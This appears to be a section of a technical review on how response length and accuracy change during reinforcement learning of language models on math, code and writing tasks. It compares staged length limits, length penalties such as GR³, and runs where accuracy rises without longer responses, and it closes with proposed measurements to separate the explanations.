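### Staged limits in AceReason-Nemotron

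Several projects start with a low length limit and raise it during training. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on mathematics with successive limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens, and their paper gives the clearest record of how response length changes as the limit rises.

During the 8K stage, the model shortened its reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped at first and recovered after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. When the limit rose to 16K, the average response grew from 4K to about 6.5K tokens within 500 steps and accuracy rose from 55% to 62%, after which both levelled off.

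The training method rules out several other explanations. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no term for format or length. The loss weighted every token in a group equally, so length normalization had no effect. Training included no penalty for drifting from the original model, and clipping had no effect because each batch was used for only one update.

As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the higher limit may have lengthened some responses before any learning took place, but this is unlikely to account for all the growth. For it to raise the average by 2,500 tokens, at least 31% of responses would have to have hit the 8K limit, even if every one of them then ran to 16K. The gradual rise over hundreds of steps also suggests that the policy changed.

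The reward for correctness probably drove the growth once the higher limit allowed it. Long attempts, which had failed under the old limit whatever their quality, could now succeed, and training would reinforce them if they did so more often than short attempts at the same problems. The plateau at 6.5K supports this reading, since responses stopped growing far below the new maximum. The data may have strengthened the effect, because Chen, Yang and colleagues had removed problems that DeepSeek-R1 could solve in fewer than 2,000 tokens and kept only some of those that took 2,000 to 4,000.

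A second run that stayed at 8K for the same 500 steps would show how much of the rise in accuracy depended on the new limit. The available comparison is between different starting limits, and it covers accuracy and GPU hours, not response length. Starting at 24K brought very little improvement, while starting at 8K gave the best final results, so a higher limit alone was not enough to produce the gain. Later stages are harder to interpret because the developers introduced more difficult problems along with the 24K and 32K limits.

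This growth was also partly a rebound. The R1-Distill model already wrote long responses before the 8K stage shortened them, so raising the limit may have let it write long responses again. Growth from a base model is different. When Chen, Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B without fine-tuning it first, responses started at around 500 tokens and grew gradually under a limit of 8K, which they later extended to 20K. The initial limit was about sixteen times the average starting length, so it can't explain why responses began to grow. They had chosen the low limit to cut off repetition and gibberish, and found that it did not stop responses from growing. Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.1% to 37.1%.

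### Length penalties as a causal test

Comparing runs that differ only in a length penalty shows how many of a model's tokens are unnecessary. Nohara and colleagues make this comparison in their study of optimal length.

Li, Lou and colleagues provide another such comparison. Their method, GR³, multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it:

$$
\hat R_i=\frac{R_i}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}
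$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of the response and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group. With the chosen $\alpha$ of 0.33, a correct response earns 0.86 at half the average length, 0.75 at the average and 0.60 at twice the average. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. Because $\bar\ell$ comes from responses to the same problem, hard problems can have longer answers without a larger penalty.

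The table shows accuracy and average tokens for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model before training, after GRPO and after GR³. The last row shows DLER, which other researchers trained from the same R1-Distill model to use fewer tokens.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4%, 13,213 | 39.4%, 14,032 | 89.8%, 6,385 | 92.1%, 3,994 |
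| GRPO | 57.1%, 11,079 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 90.3%, 7,256 | 92.1%, 5,006 |
| GR³ | 60.1%, 7,923 | 46.9%, 8,582 | 93.0%, 3,090 | 94.0%, 1,764 |
| DLER | 49.5%, 3,272 | 35.6%, 3,288 | 91.4%, 2,255 | 93.2%, 1,650 |

On MATH-500, GRPO added about 1,000 tokens to the average response, but accuracy stayed at 92.1%. GR³ used 65% fewer tokens than GRPO and was more accurate, so the extra length was unnecessary on these problems. On the harder AIME problems, GRPO shortened responses while improving accuracy, and GR³ shortened them further.

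DLER cut length further, using a quarter of the original model's tokens on AIME 2024 and losing 2.9 points. Most of the text on these problems therefore contributed little, but some of it helped. DLER's training differed in more than the penalty, so this comparison is less precise than the one between GRPO and GR³.

Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that GR³ beats GRPO because long responses spread the learning signal over many tokens that contribute little, but they don't test this explanation separately. The loss in their paper gives each token the full advantage regardless of response length, so the signal on an important step is no weaker in a long response, although more irrelevant tokens receive it too.

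They found a similar result for chat, where a learned reward model scores the answers. Under GRPO, Qwen3-8B's responses on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. With GR³, the score reached 92.8 with responses of 1,178 tokens.

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, penalize length only when the response is correct, training accuracy is already improving steadily, and the response exceeds the shortest correct length by more than a set tolerance. On logic problems, response length averaged over the training steps fell by 40%, and performance rose by 14 points. On mathematics problems, length fell by 33% with no loss of performance.

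These results provide little evidence about length at the start of training, because the penalty is applied only once accuracy is improving. Yuan, Xie and colleagues delay it because an early penalty can destabilize training and suppress exploration. A model may need long, wasteful attempts to discover a method that it can later carry out briefly. Fatemi and colleagues' two-phase training is based on the same idea. A penalty test shows which tokens the trained model can do without, but the model may have needed them while it was learning.

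### When penalties reduce accuracy

Some penalties remove useful reasoning along with the waste. After 800 training steps, Li, Lou and colleagues compared GRPO with four kinds of length control:

| Method | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 4K | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Truncation at 8K | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
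| Relative penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

Truncation at 4K removed three quarters of the tokens on both benchmarks. Scores fell by 0.7 points on MATH-500 and 8.5 on AIME, so at least under this kind of training, much more of the length was useful on AIME's harder problems.

With the relative penalty, by contrast, the model kept its accuracy on AIME but lost nearly 27 points on MATH-500. This penalty applies only to correct answers and measures how many standard deviations a response's length is from the group's average. A 50-token difference between correct answers to an easy problem can therefore bring the same penalty as a 5,000-token difference on a hard one. This may explain why the model cut its reasoning on easy problems too much.

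Another weakness of penalties that apply regardless of correctness is that a short wrong answer earns more than a long wrong one. Li, Lou and colleagues found that such a penalty made responses shrink rapidly and accuracy fall at every strength they tried. Lowering the strength can't solve the problem on its own. When all responses in a group are wrong, GRPO's normalization cancels the penalty's coefficient, as it does for a length bonus, so a weak penalty pushes towards short answers as hard as a strong one. The audio reward also subtracts for length whether or not the answer is right, but its rubric still distinguishes between wrong answers, which may be why it didn't collapse.

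Multiplying the reward doesn't remove the risk either. When 15 of 16 responses are correct, a correct response twice as long as the average earns 0.60 under GR³, less than the group's average of about 0.7. Its advantage is therefore negative, and training makes that correct response less likely. With $\alpha$ at 1.0, responses became much shorter but accuracy improved little over the starting model.

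Mu and colleagues continued training DeepScaleR-1.5B with a length reward that applied only to problems the model already solved most of the time. With an 8K limit, the reward cut average length on four mathematics benchmarks from 6,057 tokens to 4,492, while accuracy stayed close to its original level. The 8K limit alone shortened responses by only 5.6%. When the same reward was combined with a 4K limit, average accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.8%, and responses averaged 4,839 tokens, longer than with the 8K limit. On MATH-500, this combination shortened responses by 40% and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

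The 4K limit alone reduced length by 7.6%, whereas the 4K truncation run above reduced it by about three quarters. Mu and colleagues kept only checkpoints whose accuracy on a validation set had dropped by no more than one point, which would exclude heavily compressed models. They also started from a different model. The effect of a limit therefore also depends on how long training continues and how much accuracy the developers are willing to lose.

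## Accuracy gains without longer responses

Length penalties and limits shorten responses by design. But in some runs, accuracy rises while responses stay the same length or get shorter, even though the reward has no length term. Any explanation of why responses grow must also account for these runs.

### A flat median on MATH500

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several combinations of prompts and rewards, using 5,000 prompts per run. In the run closest to ordinary RLVR, the model solved MATH problems and a program checked its answers. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. In the other runs, some of which replaced the program with a learned reward model, it rose to between 77.6% and 81.0%. The base model's median response had 466 tokens, and the trained models' medians ranged from 433 to 557. The gains are probably not noise,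 since two runs with different random seeds scored only 2 points apart.

The mathematics run lacked most of the known pressures towards longer responses. Every token in a batch had the same weight, and λ was 1, so a wrong answer did not penalize stopping more than continuing. The reward depended only on correctness, and the limit of 3,072 tokens could only discourage long responses. The two likely remaining causes of growth were a higher success rate for longer attempts and a habit of checking and retrying, but the flat median suggests that neither had much effect.

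This doesn't show that the loss causes the growth in other runs. AceReason-Nemotron was trained with equal token weights, and its responses still grew once its length limit rose. The run described above was also short, with about 61,000 responses compared with more than 5 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and rare long solutions may need more training to become common. A median would hide the early part of that increase. If a tenth of the responses grew from 466 tokens to 3,000, the mean would rise by about 250 tokens while the median barely changed.

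The choice of average makes a large difference on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 chat prompts. After training on mathematics, the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. Response lengths, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, changed as follows:

| | Base model | After training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 1,444 | 861 |
| Median length | 613 | 734 |
| Responses that reached the limit | 25.6% | 3.2% |
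| Mean length of the rest (calculated) | 531 | 754 |

The mean length fell by 40% and the median rose by 20%. A quarter of the base model's responses ran to the limit, which pulled up its mean. Responses that ended on their own were 42% longer after training (last row, calculated for this report from the other figures). Part of that increase may come from long responses that used to hit the limit and now finish just before it.

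On AlpacaEval, another set of chat prompts, the median response length fell from 668 tokens to about 440. The same training therefore left the median roughly unchanged on MATH500, raised it on another benchmark and lowered it on AlpacaEval, so the flat curve on MATH500 doesn't mean that the model's behavior stayed the same.

Yin and colleagues also found that reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of responses and formatting errors from 1.8% to 0.6%, so better formatting explains only part of the gain in accuracy. But they counted endless repetition and similar breakdowns as reasoning errors. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fewer breakdowns, which would raise accuracy without changing the median length.

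### Models that start out verbose

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 small Python problems, and both models' median response got shorter. On 90 other problems, the average reward rose from 0.487 to 0.884 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.609 to 0.884 for GLM4 9B.

These models already wrote long reasoning before training. Their early responses were sometimes repetitive, and some reached the 4,096-token limit before giving an answer. Responses without a code block received the 0.25 penalty. Plesner and colleagues tentatively suggest that shorter responses helped the models finish within the limit.

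This explanation is also consistent with the loss, which divided each response's contribution by its length. That division increases the average length only when short responses fail more often than long ones. Here, the longest responses were the most likely to fail because they reached the length limit.

It is less clear how much better the models became at programming, because Plesner and colleagues did not measure how often responses were cut off or lacked code. If 35% of Qwen3 8B's responses had no code block before training, the rest already scored 0.884, and every response had a code block after training, the entire gain would come from more responses including code. For GLM4 9B, the share without code before training would have to be 24%. Shares that large may be unrealistic, since the evaluation allowed 8,192 tokens, twice the training limit, but the reward figures don't rule them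 out.

In some runs, they also added noise by reversing the test results for all responses to a problem with probability $p$. If every response in the group has a code block, this reverses the advantages too, so the expected advantage becomes $(1-2p)\hat A$. With $p=0.1$, the average gradient from correctness keeps its direction and 80% of its size, apart from the effects of clipping. Response length fell along a similar curve with and without this noise.

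With $p=0.5$, the test results carry no information on average, but the penalty for missing code remains. Qwen3 8B's average reward in these runs still rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.599. Learning to produce a code block may therefore explain part of the improvement in the ordinary runs. The evidence is weak because results differed widely between seeds and the average had fallen to 0.347 by the last common evaluation.

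Wu (2025) studied verbosity more directly in a blog post on small runs with the base model Qwen2.5-3B. The runs used three policy-gradient algorithms, including GRPO, and lasted 93 steps on MATH problems with a limit of 1,500 tokens. Test accuracy stopped improving before step 30 in every configuration, but the text after the boxed answer kept shrinking. Most of this text came from a small share of extremely long responses, which became rarer. Responses with code, which the problems did not call for, also tended to be more verbose, and they became less common.

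Accuracy had levelled off by the time Wu observed this decline, so the model did not become more accurate by writing less. The decline is still puzzling, because text after a correct answer should not affect the reward, so training should not favor stopping over continuing. Rambling may sometimes have lost the model its reward, for instance when a second boxed answer contradicted the first. Responses with code may also have hit the token limit more often before reaching an answer, and a model that learned to avoid code for that reason would also write less of it after correct answers.

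### Differences between base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* trained ten base models with the same hyperparameters and a reward for correctness alone, which makes the models easier to compare. The loss gave equal weight to every token in a group. Responses grew notably longer in nine of the models. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks still rose from 37.2% to 59.5%. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 samples, rose from 8.6% to 24.0%.

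The covariance rule gave some reason to expect this exception, since Huang and colleagues' measurements implied that token-level averaging would shorten this model's responses. This prediction's match with the result is only suggestive, because they used different training data and a low length limit.

Among the nine models whose responses grew, how much they grew seems to depend on what the base model already did. *SimpleRL-Zoo* used GPT-4o to identify verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and enumeration of cases in the responses. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost nothing to about 50% of responses. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and enumeration became three to four times as common. Changes in these behaviours tracked changes in response length.

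Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed most of the behaviours from the start, and how often they used them changed little. Their responses also grew slowly, but their average accuracy rose by 15 and 16 points, compared with 22 for Mistral-Small-24B. This supports the idea that responses lengthen while a model is learning to check and retry. A model that already does this can improve in other ways.

Response length also depended on the difficulty of the training data. Qwen2.5-7B was trained separately on three sets of about 8,000 problems each. Its responses grew longer on the harder sets and shorter on the easiest one, which combined grade-school problems with the simplest level of MATH. Easier data also led to lower final accuracy. Mistral-7B's responses became much longer on the hardest set, but its accuracy did not improve, because it rarely produced an answer that earned a reward.

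The same reward term can have opposite effects on the length of two models' responses. When a response without a boxed answer earned a reward of −1, Llama-3.1-8B's responses grew rapidly early in training with no gain in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B could already follow the format, but later in training its responses became much shorter and less accurate.

In another experiment, Mistral-Small-24B was fine-tuned on short worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. Both fine-tuned versions started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than the base model, but their accuracy and response length peaked lower, especially in the version fine-tuned for 500 steps. They also developed less checking and enumeration. A model can therefore improve while its responses stay fairly short and still fall behind a version that learned to write more, so a flat length curve doesn't prove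 that longer responses would be useless. The fine-tuning may also have reduced the variety of the model's attempts, so length alone may not explain the difference.

### Thinking that stops growing

Responses can also stop growing partway through a run. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B to write long texts such as essays and reports. The model first planned the text in a separate thinking section, which grew longer early in training and then levelled off.

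The reward came from separate scores for writing quality, format and length rather than from a verifier. Another model chose a target length for each request. With a target of 2,700 to 3,300 words, for example, an output of 1,350 words would earn half the length score. This reward explains why the output approached the target length, but not how the model divided its tokens between planning and writing.

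Wu and colleagues attribute the plateau to saturation, meaning that once a plan is good enough, drafting whole paragraphs in advance adds little and uses up space. Planning clearly helped. With it, the model reached an Elo rating, based on pairwise comparisons, of 1,221 on their writing benchmark, compared with 668 for a model trained to write without planning. This does not show that the plateau was the best length, because no run held thinking to a longer or shorter length.

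The output limit is another possible explanation. Thinking and the final text shared 14,000 tokens, so a very long plan could leave too little room for the text. Even if longer planning improved the writing, the risk of running out of space could have cancelled the incentive to plan more.

Further pre-training on 30 billion tokens, mostly books, reports and papers, also improved quality with only slightly longer thinking, raising the final rating from 1,221 to 1,447. Wu and colleagues contrast writing with mathematics, where they say reasoning can expand almost without limit. The flat median on MATH500 and AceReason-Nemotron's plateau at about 6,500 tokens are evidence against that contrast.

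### How accuracy can rise at constant length

The simplest possibility is that the useful procedure is already short and the model learns to carry it out more reliably. Suppose a solution to a MATH500 problem has ten steps and each must be right. Cutting the error rate per step by a third, from 3.3% to 2.2%, would raise accuracy from 71.6% to 79.8%, which is the whole gain in the mathematics run, without adding any tokens. Real solutions vary in length and their errors are not independent, but the calculation shows how small the change in each step could be.

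Training could also favour the more accurate of two equally long methods. If a model uses two 400-token methods equally often, and they succeed 80% and 50% of the time, its accuracy is 65%. If training leads it to choose the better method 90% of the time, its accuracy rises to 77% and its responses stay at 400 tokens. Most of the ordinary instruction-tuned models that Wang and colleagues tested came close to this equal-length case, since their correct and wrong responses were similar in length.

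In the mathematics run, the chance that at least one of 32 sampled responses was correct rose from 33.3% to 38.9% on the 2024–2026 AIME problems. This increase doesn't show that the model learned new methods, because such selection could also have caused it. If selection alone doubles the success rate on a problem from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one success in 32 samples rises from 28% to 48%.

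A model that learns to retry should still write only slightly more on easy problems. If it checks its answers perfectly and can make up to ten attempts, it needs 1.1 attempts on average when each has a 90% chance of success, and 6.5 when each has a 10% chance. Retrying would therefore add about 10% to responses on the easy problem and make them more than six times as long on the hard one. This fits Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour on the easiest data, although it explains only why responses didn't grow, not why they got shorter.

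Average length can also stay flat because two changes cancel. If responses to easy problems shrink from 600 tokens to 400 while those to hard problems grow from 1,000 to 1,200, the average over equal numbers stays at 800. Changes can also cancel when rambling disappears and useful reasoning gets longer. On Arena-Hard, the mean fell because the loss of responses that ran to the limit outweighed the growth among the rest. If fewer responses had run to the limit at the start, the mean could have stayed the same.

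### Measurements that separate the reasons

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to sample many responses to a fixed set of problems before and after training. The problems should range from easy to hard, and the limit should be high enough that few responses reach it. The same samples would then support several measurements:

| Possible reason for flat or falling length | Measurement | Expected result |
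|---|---|---|
| The useful procedure is already short | Errors per step among solutions that use the same method | Errors fall, and the number of steps stays the same |
| Training selects among equally long methods | Share and accuracy of each method | Shares change, and accuracy within each method stays the same |
| The model starts out verbose | Repetition and text after the first answer | Both fall, and the useful reasoning stays about as long |
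| Problems are too easy for retries to pay | Attempts per response, by the problem's initial success rate | Attempts increase only on harder problems |
| Opposing pressures cancel | Change in length for each problem, separately for correct and wrong responses | Some lengths rise and others fall |

Two measures from *SimpleRL-Zoo* would help with verbose models: the share of responses that reach the length limit and the average length of those that end before it. For most of its models, fewer than 5% of responses reached the limit while the average length of the rest rose steadily, so endless repetition can't explain their growth. However, that average also rises when a long response that used to hit the limit starts to finish and is counted in it, even if no other response has changed.

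Sampling alone can't show why response length changed. For the Python runs, the most informative experiment would be to repeat Qwen3 8B's training with a 16,000-token limit and no penalty for missing code, keeping everything else the same. If responses then grew, the original limit or the penalty had been preventing growth. If they still got shorter, the models had probably been writing more than these problems required.
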